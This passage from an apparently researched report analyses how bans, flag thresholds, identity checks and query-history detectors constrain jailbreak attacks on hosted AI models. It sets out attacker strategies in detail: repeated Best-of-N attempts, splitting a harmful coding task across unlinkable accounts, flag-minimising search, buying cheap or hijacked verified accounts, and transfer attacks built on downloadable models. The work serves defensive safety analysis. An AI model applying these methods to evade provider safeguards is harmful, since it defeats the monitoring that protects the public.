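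The delay is still useful if the company uses it to notice the flags and close the account. It has time to do that in 7.6 days, but may not in the 11 hours the same search would take at 1,000 queries a minute.

In this kind of search, the attacker uses each query to learn which of several candidate texts is slightly better. The one-account formula doesn't suit it, because that formula treats each query as a separate attempt at the final answer. Instead, the number of accounts needed is the number of flagged queries divided by the number of flags an account survives. If the service flagged one query in ten, 660,000 queries would produce 66,000 flags and use up 6,600 accounts at ten flags each. If it flagged half of them, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts.

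Attacking an easier target takes far fewer accounts. In a smaller experiment, Davies and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the classifier, and the search finished within 25,000 to 30,000 queries. With one query in ten flagged, an attacker would need 250 to 300 accounts. An attacker might conceivably obtain 300 accounts, but obtaining 33,000 would be a large operation in itself.

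### Attackers who improve

Like the simpler formula, the formula with bans doesn't fit attacks that adapt or sets of requests that differ in difficulty.

An attacker who loses an account keeps what they learned on it. Suppose *p* starts at 0.001 and doubles after every ten accounts, because the attacker drops wordings that fail. With *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the attacker then needs about 22 accounts on average instead of 51. In practice *f* would probably fall too, because an attacker who learns what gets past the model often learns what gets past the checks. That would reduce the number of accounts further.

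The company can also train its classifiers on the attempts it has flagged, and a detector that stores past queries, such as TwinGate, gets better at recognising an attack as attempts accumulate. If the company's defences improve faster than the attacker, *p* falls from one account to the next and 51 is too low.

Attempts may also be too similar to count as separate chances. If a model refuses a prompt because of its topic, a thousand versions with different punctuation may all fail for the same reason. An attacker or tester who treats them as a thousand independent tries will overestimate the chance that one succeeds.

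### Requests of unequal difficulty

An average success rate can combine requests with very different chances of success. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance of getting an answer on each attempt, and the other nine never get one. The average is 0.001, as before. For the easy request, the attacker has an 18% chance per account and needs five or six accounts on average. For the other nine, no number of accounts is enough. The figure of 51 accounts is therefore wrong for both groups.

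Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to deal with this. (This Feng is not the one whose team got past Blacklight.) They let each request have its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests answered at least once is then approximately

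1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The important part is *N*^(−α). Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unanswered requests by 10^(−α). With α = 0.4, it leaves 40% of them unanswered, however many the attacker has already tried.

The table compares this with the simple formula, using α = 0.4 and β = 4 from one of the team's simulations. With these values, the average chance per attempt is about 9%.

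| Attempts per request | Answered if every request has a 9% chance | Answered if the chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 20 | 85% | 52% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% |

In the earlier example, an account that closed at the tenth flag lasted about 20 attempts. If bans limited an attacker to 20 attempts per request instead of 1,000, the share of requests answered would fall from 89% to 52% when the chance of success varies between requests. Bans would protect many of the hard requests but hardly any of the easy ones, because the attacker gets those in the first few tries. A company worried about a particular request therefore needs to know how hard that request is, since the average over a test set is a poor guide to any single request.

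Feng and colleagues tested how well results from 100 attempts per request predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as attempts increase, as it did for DeepInception and rewriting. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started behind the ADV-LLM attack but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

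The threat model doesn't include bans. The attacker sends thousands of attempts in parallel, which on a live service would fit as many as possible into the time before detection.

The Beta curve doesn't always fit, either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports results for a combination of jailbreak methods with 100 tries per request. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, a long tail succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded. No single Beta curve has that shape. The study added a separate group of requests with no chance of success, but still concluded that the assumed mixture was the part of the method that failed.

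A hundred failed attempts also don't prove that a request is safe. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, all 100 will fail nine times out of ten. An attacker with 51 accounts would make about 1,000 attempts, so the number of accounts matters most for requests that never succeed in such a test.

### The price of flagged and unflagged queries

An attacker can also look for a way to get the same information with fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues, who proposed counting flagged queries more heavily than others, tested how far attacks on image classifiers can do this. They first measured existing attacks on ImageNet photographs and found that 50% to 84% of queries were flagged.

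This is because these attacks repeatedly search for the exact point at which a picture stops passing and starts being flagged, halving the remaining distance each time. About half the trial pictures are therefore flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which a dropped egg survives. With 10,000 floors, repeatedly halving the range of possible floors takes about 13 drops and breaks six or seven eggs on average. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which may take 10,000 drops. With two eggs, they can go up 100 floors at a time until the first one breaks, then check the last 100 floors one by one, for at most about 200 drops.

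The team rebuilt several attacks to follow this principle. The table gives ImageNet results relative to the original version of each attack. RayS limits how much any one pixel may change, while OPT and HopSkipJump limit the combined size of all the changes.

| Attack and search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, one step at a time | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times more |
| RayS, coarse steps then fine | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
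| OPT, one step at a time | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times more |
| OPT, coarse steps then fine | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times more |
| HopSkipJump, one step at a time | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times more |
| HopSkipJump, coarse steps then fine | 1.3 times more | 30 times more |

Across all the tests, the number of flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction overstates the improvement because it came from OPT, an old and inefficient attack. Modifying OPT cut its flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, but unmodified HopSkipJump needed only 953.

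Whether reducing flagged queries is worth making more unflagged ones depends on how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker. The version of RayS with coarse and fine steps is clearly worthwhile because it saves queries of both kinds. The rebuilt HopSkipJump attack saves about 340 flagged queries but adds more than 1.1 million unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

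In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio from the published rules of two social networks. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in one album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after repeated violations, which the team guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. The HopSkipJump result falls inside that range, so the attack might or might not be worthwhile, and they doubt that it is practical.

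They also attacked a commercial nudity detector with 200 pictures. The original RayS typically needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of them flagged, and the rebuilt version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If an account lasts for seven flags, the attacker needs 25 accounts for the original and 12 for the rebuilt version. Facebook's rule was less strict than this. The seventh violation brought only a one-day restriction, so an attacker willing to wait could have used fewer accounts.

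Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that attacks built only to avoid flags treat unflagged queries as unlimited. In their example, an attack on the social network X makes 100 flagged queries and about a million unflagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. If the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the daily limit of 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries use up about 400. Debenedetti and colleagues' own figures for HopSkipJump give a similar result, with about 60 accounts for flagged queries and 470 for unflagged ones.

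The 400 accounts are equivalent to 400 days of one account's allowance, so an attacker with ten accounts could send the same million queries in about six weeks. The rate limit therefore matters even to an attacker who is rarely flagged, because unflagged queries still take time or accounts to send.

Salmani and colleagues designed attacks for any price ratio. Their cost formula charges 1 for an unflagged query and *c*\* for a flagged one. Attacks that count all queries alike assume *c*\* = 1, and those that count only flags assume that it is infinite. Two changes let an attack adjust to the values in between:

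- When the attack searches for the point at which a picture starts to draw flags, it divides the remaining distance in the ratio 1 to *c*\* instead of in half. At *c*\* = 1 this is ordinary halving, and at infinity it is the one-step-at-a-time search. At *c*\* = 1,000, ordinary halving costs about 2.5 times as much.
- When it samples pictures to decide which way to move, it takes them from slightly inside the safe side, so that fewer draw flags, and gives more weight to those that do.

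With *c*\* at 2 or 5, the changes to the attacks made little difference. At 100 and 1,000, the new sampling method alone let attacks succeed with roughly 40% smaller changes to the picture for the same total cost. The new attacks also beat Debenedetti and colleagues' version of HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted toward the cost.

Neither study included a stateful detector such as Blacklight. Moving towards a boundary in small steps produces thousands of nearly identical pictures, so such a detector would flag many of the "unflagged" queries, and the reduction in flagged queries could disappear.

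Jailbreakers face the same trade-off in a simpler form. Suppose a blunt attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (*p* = 0.001) and is flagged on half of them (*f* = 0.5), while a cautious one succeeds half as often but is flagged only once in 20 attempts. On average, the blunt attack needs 1,000 attempts, 500 flags and 51 accounts, and the cautious one needs 2,000 attempts, 100 flags and about 11 accounts. A test that measured only success per request would rank the blunt attack first. Salmani and colleagues suggest that their search could improve jailbreaks too, but they point out that it would be hard to adapt because text doesn't change by small degrees as a picture does.

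### Bans in a safety case

A company has to combine all this with an estimate of how much attackers will put up with. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the project.

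This company suspends an account for a time after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them. It reports the worst cases to the authorities, and its identity checks make a new account hard to get. To measure the effect of bans, it runs two tests:

- In the main test, paid attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The company never closes their accounts. It tells them when it would have done so, and adds time to their score.
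- In the ban test, another team tries to get past the identity checks. Their results determine how much time to add for each ban, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

Clymer and colleagues test bans separately from jailbreaks because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results vary more. In the jailbreak test, testers keep their accounts but have time added for each ban they would have received, which gives them a reason to avoid flags that a simple exemption from bans would not. If the ban test showed that replacing an account takes six hours, a tester who would have lost eight accounts would have 48 hours added.

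The main test produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered against the time they spent evading the safeguards. The company uses these curves to work out how far the safeguards delay a novice. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests on an unprotected model. On the protected one they need

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

days, where *E*(*r*) is the time that evasion takes. The model assumes that the novice is then exactly as likely to succeed as someone who had spent *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected model. For example, 60 requests at three a day take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40, a novice who would give up after a month never reaches the sixtieth answer. Experts estimate how long novices persist, and the company calculates how much harm the safeguards prevent.

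Measuring everything in time makes bans comparable with other safeguards, but the result then depends heavily on the ban test. The attacker in the first example had to replace an account about 50 times. Bans add about eight hours if each replacement takes ten minutes, but 50 days if each takes a day, and most novices would presumably stop in that case. A ban may also scare someone off or leave them with no identity to use, and neither effect has an obvious equivalent in hours. Leaving these effects out makes the risk estimate too high, which is safer than making it too low.

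The safety case also allows for a delay in detecting weaknesses in the safeguards as a whole. The company keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example inputs, risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a fix within a month was soon enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days. They also describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

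### What a test should report

A reader can apply these formulas to a published jailbreak test only if the testers recorded enough detail. Debenedetti and colleagues want total and flagged queries counted separately, and suggest judging a defence by how many flagged queries an attack needs before it works. Nguyen and colleagues ask for records of individual attempts. The formulas use the chance of success per attempt, which a reader can't work out from a statement that half the requests got an answer within 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also want testers to send the plain requests as many times as the jailbreak, to show how much of the success comes from repetition.

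For a model behind an account, a useful report would include the following:

| Item | What to record | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The time and result of each one, for each request | The chance per attempt, and whether it rises as the attacker learns |
| Flagged queries | How many, and which check flagged them | The number of accounts needed at any threshold |
| Accounts used | How many the testers opened and lost, and whether the service linked them | The cost at any price per account |
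| Detection delay | Time and queries from the first attack query to the first flag, and to the first action against the account | The number of free attempts at other rate limits |
| Enforcement status | On, off, testers exempt, or bans announced but not carried out | Whether an ordinary user would have faced the same conditions |

The service's staff would have to supply some of this information, since a tester may see only a refusal and not know whether it counted as a flag. They wouldn't have to reveal how many flags close an account, because readers can try several values for that number.

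The tester who made 1,000 attempts at 50 harmful requests and reported a 40% success rate could also report how many attempts the service flagged while enforcement was off. If it flagged 430, readers could estimate that the same campaign would have used up 43 accounts if each were banned after ten flags, or about nine if each were banned after 50.

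## Multiple accounts and identity checks

How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to get another account. In the earlier example, a jailbreak that worked once in a thousand tries used up 51 accounts on average. Getting that many is a serious obstacle if each account requires a passport, but a minor expense if each requires only a text message. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) credit John Douceur with showing that a system can't in general prevent one unless a central authority vouches for identities. A company that hosts a model can act as that authority, but checking identities costs money and puts some users off.

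Blacklight and PIHA use a query store shared by all accounts instead of bans because extra accounts are cheap. Feng and colleagues write that the 2019 detector, which does ban accounts, can be "trivially broken" for the same reason. A shared store works less well when the attacker asks for the same things as ordinary customers, a problem Sun and colleagues studied in August 2026.

### Linkable groups and access coalitions

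Sun and colleagues distinguish between the requests a service can connect and the requests whose answers end up in the same hands:

- A linkable group is a set of requests that appear to come from one user, judging by the account, timing, network route and similar records.
- An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers one person or team collects. The service can't see this group, because the collecting happens elsewhere.

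Coalitions and linkable groups often differ. For example, an attacker with three unlinkable accounts is one coalition spread over three linkable groups, while ten colleagues who share a login but not their results are ten coalitions in one linkable group. Brown and colleagues designed their detector to judge each user's history on the assumption that each user keeps one account, so it needs coalitions and linkable groups to match.

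In the earlier example, three accounts ask for programs to search folders, compress files and upload them, which together make a tool for stealing data. The company's records are the same whether one attacker or three strangers sent the requests, so any rule it applies to those records gives the same result in both cases. If it allows all three requests, an attacker gets the tool. If it blocks the upload request, it stops an attacker but also turns away a harmless programmer when the requests come from strangers.

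Sun and colleagues' proof also applies to a company that drafts answers and inspects them, examines the model's internal activity, or retrains the model on requests as they arrive, because all of these methods start from the same records.

### One attempt at each piece

The company can still make attacks less likely to succeed by blocking some requests for the pieces, but this also blocks some requests from harmless users. Sun and colleagues calculate the best possible tradeoff between stopping attacks and serving harmless users for an ideal defender that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which piece each request is for.

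Suppose 10 harmless people want A, 30 want B and 50 want C. The attacker needs all three pieces, so the defender can stop the attack by withholding any one of them. Withholding A turns away the fewest harmless people, 10. If the defender instead tosses a coin once and blocks every request for A only on heads, on average it stops half of such attacks and turns away five harmless people.

With several harmful tasks to guard against, the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee for every task is

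1 − *B*/*D*

where *B* is the average number of harmless requests blocked, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task by withholding the cheapest piece of each. When *B* reaches *D*, the rate is zero. In the study's data, *D* was 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A company willing to block only 1% of them could block about 114, which would leave attackers with a success rate of about 94%.

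This formula assumes that nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the harmless ones, but account history can. If the harmless requests for A come from a few regular customers and the attacker's comes from a new account, the company can block newcomers and serve the regulars. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking only 0.8% of the harmless requests. When they assigned harmless requests to accounts at random many times, the median attack success rate was 80% with 1% of those requests blocked.

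### Why retries remove the protection

An attacker who can try again gets the piece unless the company blocks every attempt. Harmless users also try again after a wrongful block, so the company has to block them repeatedly too. If each person makes up to *R* attempts, the lowest possible attack success rate becomes

1 − β / (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)β])

where β is the share of harmless requests blocked, and *d* is the share of harmless users who want the pieces the company has chosen to withhold. For small β, the bottom of the fraction grows almost in proportion to *R*, so ten attempts leave the company with roughly a tenth of the protection it had with one. In the favourable arrangement, where blocking under 1% of harmless requests stopped every one-attempt attack, success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen, if the company keeps to a 1% limit.

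Part of this effect comes from how one counts wrongful blocks. Someone whose five attempts are all blocked adds five blocked requests but is only one dissatisfied customer. Sun and colleagues show that if the company counts customers instead of requests, the number of attempts drops out of the formula.

But that version still assumes the company can keep blocking the same piece however the attacker asks for it. A real attacker can change the request after each refusal. Suppose a task has four pieces and each request for a piece gets through half the time. With one attempt per piece, the attacker gets all four about 6% of the time. With five attempts per piece, that rises to 88%. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works, only whether the last request got an answer. In a simulation with 3,072 settings, a fixed approach had a median success rate of 47%, while a standard learning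 algorithm that saw only which requests were blocked or answered reached 99%.

### The test on 91 programming tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested detectors that have to work from the wording of requests. They started with 491 invented hacking-related programming tasks, which they ran only on isolated computers, and kept a task if it met these conditions:

- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
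- The attacker's own model, a downloadable one without its refusals, couldn't complete the task alone.
- The hosted model answered a separate request for each piece, and the code worked.
- The pieces worked together as the complete program.

This left 262 tasks. For each piece, the team generated harmless requests that varied the setting, language and style, and kept those whose answers passed the same tests as the attacker's code. The main experiments used the 91 tasks with at least ten such requests for every piece, which had 365 pieces and 11,393 harmless requests in total.

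The team repeatedly changed which request belonged to the attacker without changing the text, so that a detector could not identify the attacker from the wording. The detector could therefore do well only by finding evidence of who would combine the answers.

The ten policies compared were one that blocked nothing, eight working detectors, and one with an unfair advantage, an exact list of the pieces that each request asked for. A policy met the standard if it blocked at most 1% of harmless requests for the same code and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table gives some of the results for 11 families of tasks that were new to the defences, with one attempt per piece. It also includes a hypothetical defence that knows who will combine the answers.

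| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same code blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best detector within both limits | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Monitor that keeps a running summary of related requests | 2.5% | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| Exact record of pieces released, for all users together | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Exact record of pieces released, for each linkable group | 100% | 0% | 0% |
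| Imaginary defence that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both exact records classify the purpose of every request correctly. The record kept for all users together still blocks a quarter of the harmless requests, because it combines requests from unrelated users as if they came from one attacker. When a separate record is kept for each group, no single record contains enough pieces of an attack to trigger a block.

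Some of the detectors did badly on new tasks because Sun and colleagues had set the thresholds on other tasks. They then tried setting the thresholds on the new tasks, which a real company couldn't do in advance. Attackers still succeeded at least 96% of the time within the 1% limit. Stopping every attack meant blocking 65% of the harmless requests for the same code.

Retries removed most of the remaining protection. When there were about 12 harmless requests for the same code for each attack request, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time against every policy within both limits, and they always succeeded with two attempts per piece. When there was only one harmless request per attack request, attackers succeeded against the running-summary monitor 40% of the time with one attempt and 84% with five.

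The team also checked that a good defence could score well in their test. In a setting that favoured the defender, a simple word-based classifier let through about 9% of one-attempt attacks, and a detector that recorded which pieces had been released let through none. When attackers could retry once, both let through about 99%.

### How far the result extends

The study covers only decomposition attacks. It is strong evidence that query-history detection can't stop people who split a task across unlinkable accounts, but weak evidence about people who keep rewording a forbidden request and get flagged on every account.

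The limits on wrongful blocks also matter a great deal. In one of the team's simulations, harmless requests for the sensitive code made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. With an exact record, blocking a quarter of them, or about 155 in every million harmless requests, would stop every one-attempt attack. A real service would have to block more, because none has an exact record. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over all traffic understates the burden of such a defence, which falls on people who write that kind of code for a living. A company might accept that burden anyway, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

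The tasks also cover only one field, and the team doesn't estimate how many real customers look like newcomers or what an unlinkable account costs.

The theorem doesn't cover evidence about identity. If the accounts asking for A, B and C paid with the same card, the company could treat them as one group and withhold C. The more accounts it links correctly, the closer its results come to those of the imaginary defence. Making each new identity cost money would also help, but how much depends on the price.

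### What a new account costs

The best public prices come from social media and shopping sites. Many of these send a code by text message to a new user's phone, and a market has grown up in verifications for fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracks its prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 was:

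| Country | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". When the team bought verifications for fake American Facebook accounts, 21% worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, a 26-cent verification costs about $1.24 per working account.

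Even these prices may overstate what a new account costs, because one phone number can often support several accounts. Maleki and colleagues write the cost per account as *K*/*m* + *c*, where *K* is the price of the number, *m* is how many accounts it supports, and *c* is the additional cost of each account. If a number costs $2 and supports five accounts, and each account costs another 50 cents, the attacker pays 90 cents per account, while a company that assumes one number per account would estimate $2.50. Using published prices for phone verification, they find that estimates based on this assumption are between 1.6 and 4.3 times too high.

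Raising the price of the number mostly hurts honest users. If the number went up to $4, someone with one account would pay $2 more, while the attacker would pay 40 cents more per account. Limiting each number to one account would make the attacker pay the full $2.50 for each account without charging honest users with one account more. Maleki and colleagues' model applies to anything a service requires for sign-up that several accounts can share, so a company that asks for a payment card or identity document should limit how many accounts each one can support.

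Nobody has published a comparable index for AI services, which may also ask for a payment card, but the social media prices still give a rough idea of how much bans add to the cost of a jailbreak. A stronger check is to require an identity document, and *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), a study of how to verify internet users, puts the price of a false one at about $200. The table applies these prices to earlier examples, assuming that the service closes an account at the tenth flag. The long search is UK AISI's 660,000-query search against Anthropic's classifiers.

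| Price of each new account | Jailbreak that works once in 1,000 tries (51 accounts) | Long search, one query in ten flagged (6,600 accounts) | Long search, half of queries flagged (33,000 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $13 | $1,700 | $8,600 |
| $4.93 | $250 | $32,500 | $163,000 |
| $200 | $10,200 | $1.3 million | $6.6 million |

The queries for the long search cost about $330, so bans could make it several times more expensive even at 26 cents an account. Bans would hardly matter to someone with the simpler jailbreak unless accounts were expensive. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, which would cover 51 false documents but far fewer than 6,600. These totals leave out the time to set up accounts and the risk of prosecution, and they hold only if the attacker can find that many accounts for sale.

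### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Large organisations can evidently obtain thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly trained their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

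By September 2026, the reported numbers were larger. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that some organisations, including Moonshot, create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The report adds that illegal markets sell stolen card details and hijacked AI accounts. The accused companies did not respond to CNBC, so the figures come only from Anthropic.

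Accounts used for distillation are easier to keep open than accounts used for jailbreaking, because questions about coding or reasoning look harmless. The 24,000 distillation accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, while an attacker whose jailbreak attempts are flagged half the time would reach ten flags after about 20 attempts. The disclosures show that well-funded groups can get tens of thousands of accounts, but an individual might not be able to, and accounts used for jailbreaking might not last as long.

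Anthropic connected many of these accounts. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*, the evidence included shared payment methods and coordinated timing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* adds internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Such evidence can link thousands of separate accounts, but it is less useful against a person with a handful of accounts, whose activity doesn't stand out in the same way.

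Resellers can put many people's queries into one account. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese AI companies sent their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and passed off the answers as their own. A detector might mistake unrelated customers sharing such an account for a single attacker.

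Removing fake accounts after they are opened also raises their price, but perhaps not by much. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested seven social media platforms with paid manipulation. The platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate in the centre's series of tests, yet manipulation was still cheap. If half of all accounts disappear before they are useful, the price per useful account only doubles. Klein says that stopping the networks completely is very hard but that slowing them down is worth the effort.

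### Identity checks and vetted access

A company can further raise the price of each new account by checking who the user is. The checks range from a phone number or payment card to a government document or proof of employment. OpenAI requires an identity or age check for some accounts. A document check also lets a company recognise a banned person who returns under the same name.

Supporters of identity checks often compare them to banking rules. Banks must identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. A customer can split a large cash deposit into small ones that fall below the reporting threshold, much as a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. A bank can add up one customer's deposits because it knows which accounts belong to that customer. An AI company that identified its users could connect one user's requests across accounts in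 the same way.

The comparison with banks no longer holds once the answer leaves the service. The recipient's bank has a record of a transfer, so investigators can follow the money from one account to the next. Nobody keeps a record when three people paste their answers into one document. Identity checks would show that three accounts belonged to three real people, but not that the three were working together. Banks' identity checks have a similar weakness when customers lend their accounts to criminals.

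Vetted access applies strict checks to only a few uses. Anthropic wants to reserve its strongest biology help for users it has vetted, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. If ordinary accounts can't get detailed help with viruses, an attacker gains little by opening another one and needs a vetted account instead. A filter still has to recognise such requests, so a jailbreak that disguises the subject could get past it.

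This approach also reduces the harm from false positives. A virologist whose work constantly sets off the classifier can show the company where they work and continue, which counting flags alone would not allow. There are far fewer vetted accounts than ordinary ones, so staff could realistically review each vetted account.

A company that vets an account holder learns about their background, but not what they will do next. Vetting can also miss the people who use the account. In the chikungunya case, a company that vetted only the platform would have known nothing about the dozens of researchers using it.

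### Privacy and exclusion

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Verifying a user's identity attaches a real name to those conversations, which a leak, a court order or a curious employee could expose. Linking accounts without identity documents raises the same concern. PC Gamer mentions a reader's remark that Anthropic seemed to be announcing how easily it could identify its users.

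*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of 15 companies that run age checks for adult websites in Europe, points out that adults who value their privacy may use email or text messages to avoid handing over more sensitive details. But all three companies that offered an email check rejected the researchers' personal addresses, so such a check can turn away people who should pass. The only company that offered a check by text message accepted a phone number that didn't establish the user's age, so its check could admit people who are too young.

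An AI company could reduce the risk by having a separate firm check the document and report only that the user is a real person who hasn't registered before. This would limit each person to one account without giving the AI company their name, though the checking firm would still have to handle the documents. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing other personal information.

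Strict checks also exclude people who have no passport or payment card, or who live in a country the company doesn't serve. Vetting by employer favours large universities over independent security researchers and small laboratories, whose harmless work may look just as suspicious. Companies therefore have reason to ask for documents only where the possible harm is severe. Most people never need help with viruses or malware, so a check limited to those subjects would not affect them.

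### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An identity check adds no more to an attacker's costs than the cheapest way around it. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found criminals reselling access to hijacked online accounts for $1 to $30 each. If the owner of a hijacked AI account has already passed a $200 check, an attacker could get past the check for much less by buying the account. At $30 each, the 51 accounts in the simplest example would cost about $1,500 instead of $10,200. The resale prices aren't specific to AI services, though, and a verified account with access to sensitive topics would probably sell for more.

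Banning a stolen account also punishes its owner, who may lose their work and have to appeal. A company can reduce thefts by requiring a second proof of identity at login, and can repeat the check when an account's behaviour changes suddenly. The repeat check catches some thieves but also interrupts honest users who have bought a new laptop or gone on holiday.

Some people sell their accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a job advertisement that offered people ten cents each to open a YouTube account and hand it over. The advertiser accepted 2,290 workers, at a total cost of about $229. Real people opened the accounts, so a sign-up check that the user is human would have passed them all.

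An AI account that required a passport would presumably sell for much more today, because the seller's own name would be tied to whatever the buyer did with it. The seller might also permanently lose access. How much these risks deter sellers depends on whether the company keeps a record of banned identities and whether the police ever follow up, and there is no published evidence on either for AI services.

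## Attacks prepared outside the monitored service

Identity checks, account linking and flag counts all depend on queries that reach the company, but an attacker can do much of the work elsewhere. They can develop a jailbreak on a model they run themselves, use one that somebody else found, or send the harmful request to a downloadable model instead.

### Developing the attack on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops an input on one model and then uses it on another, with few or no trial queries to the second. Chen and colleagues' image detector can't catch this, so they paired it with ensemble adversarial training. In this method, the company running the classifier alters pictures until they fool several other classifiers, then trains its own to label those pictures correctly.

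To test the method, the team altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool a separate classifier, then sent them to the company's classifier. They gave the attacker an advantage by training the separate classifier on the same pictures as the company's. The table shows how often the company's classifier made a mistake.

| Company's classifier | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack, any wrong label | Carlini and Wagner's attack, any wrong label | Carlini and Wagner's attack, chosen label |
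|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Trained to resist | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

After training, the classifier mislabelled altered pictures about as often as ordinary ones, so the attacker gained very little from the alterations. However, the training nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary customers' pictures. The Boundary Attack, which searches with queries, still succeeded in 95% of runs against the trained classifier, but it triggered the detector 391 times on average.

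Altered pictures can still transfer to much larger models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes tests on five hosted models that read pictures and text: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The altered pictures misled these models 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. But these attacks only make a model mistake one picture for another.

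Pictures designed as jailbreaks have worked much less well. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers built one using Qwen2-VL-7B, a small downloadable model. GPT-5 answered 26% of the harmful requests with the picture and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20% with it and 30% without it. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difference in size between Qwen2-VL-7B and the hosted models, which are about ten times larger or more.

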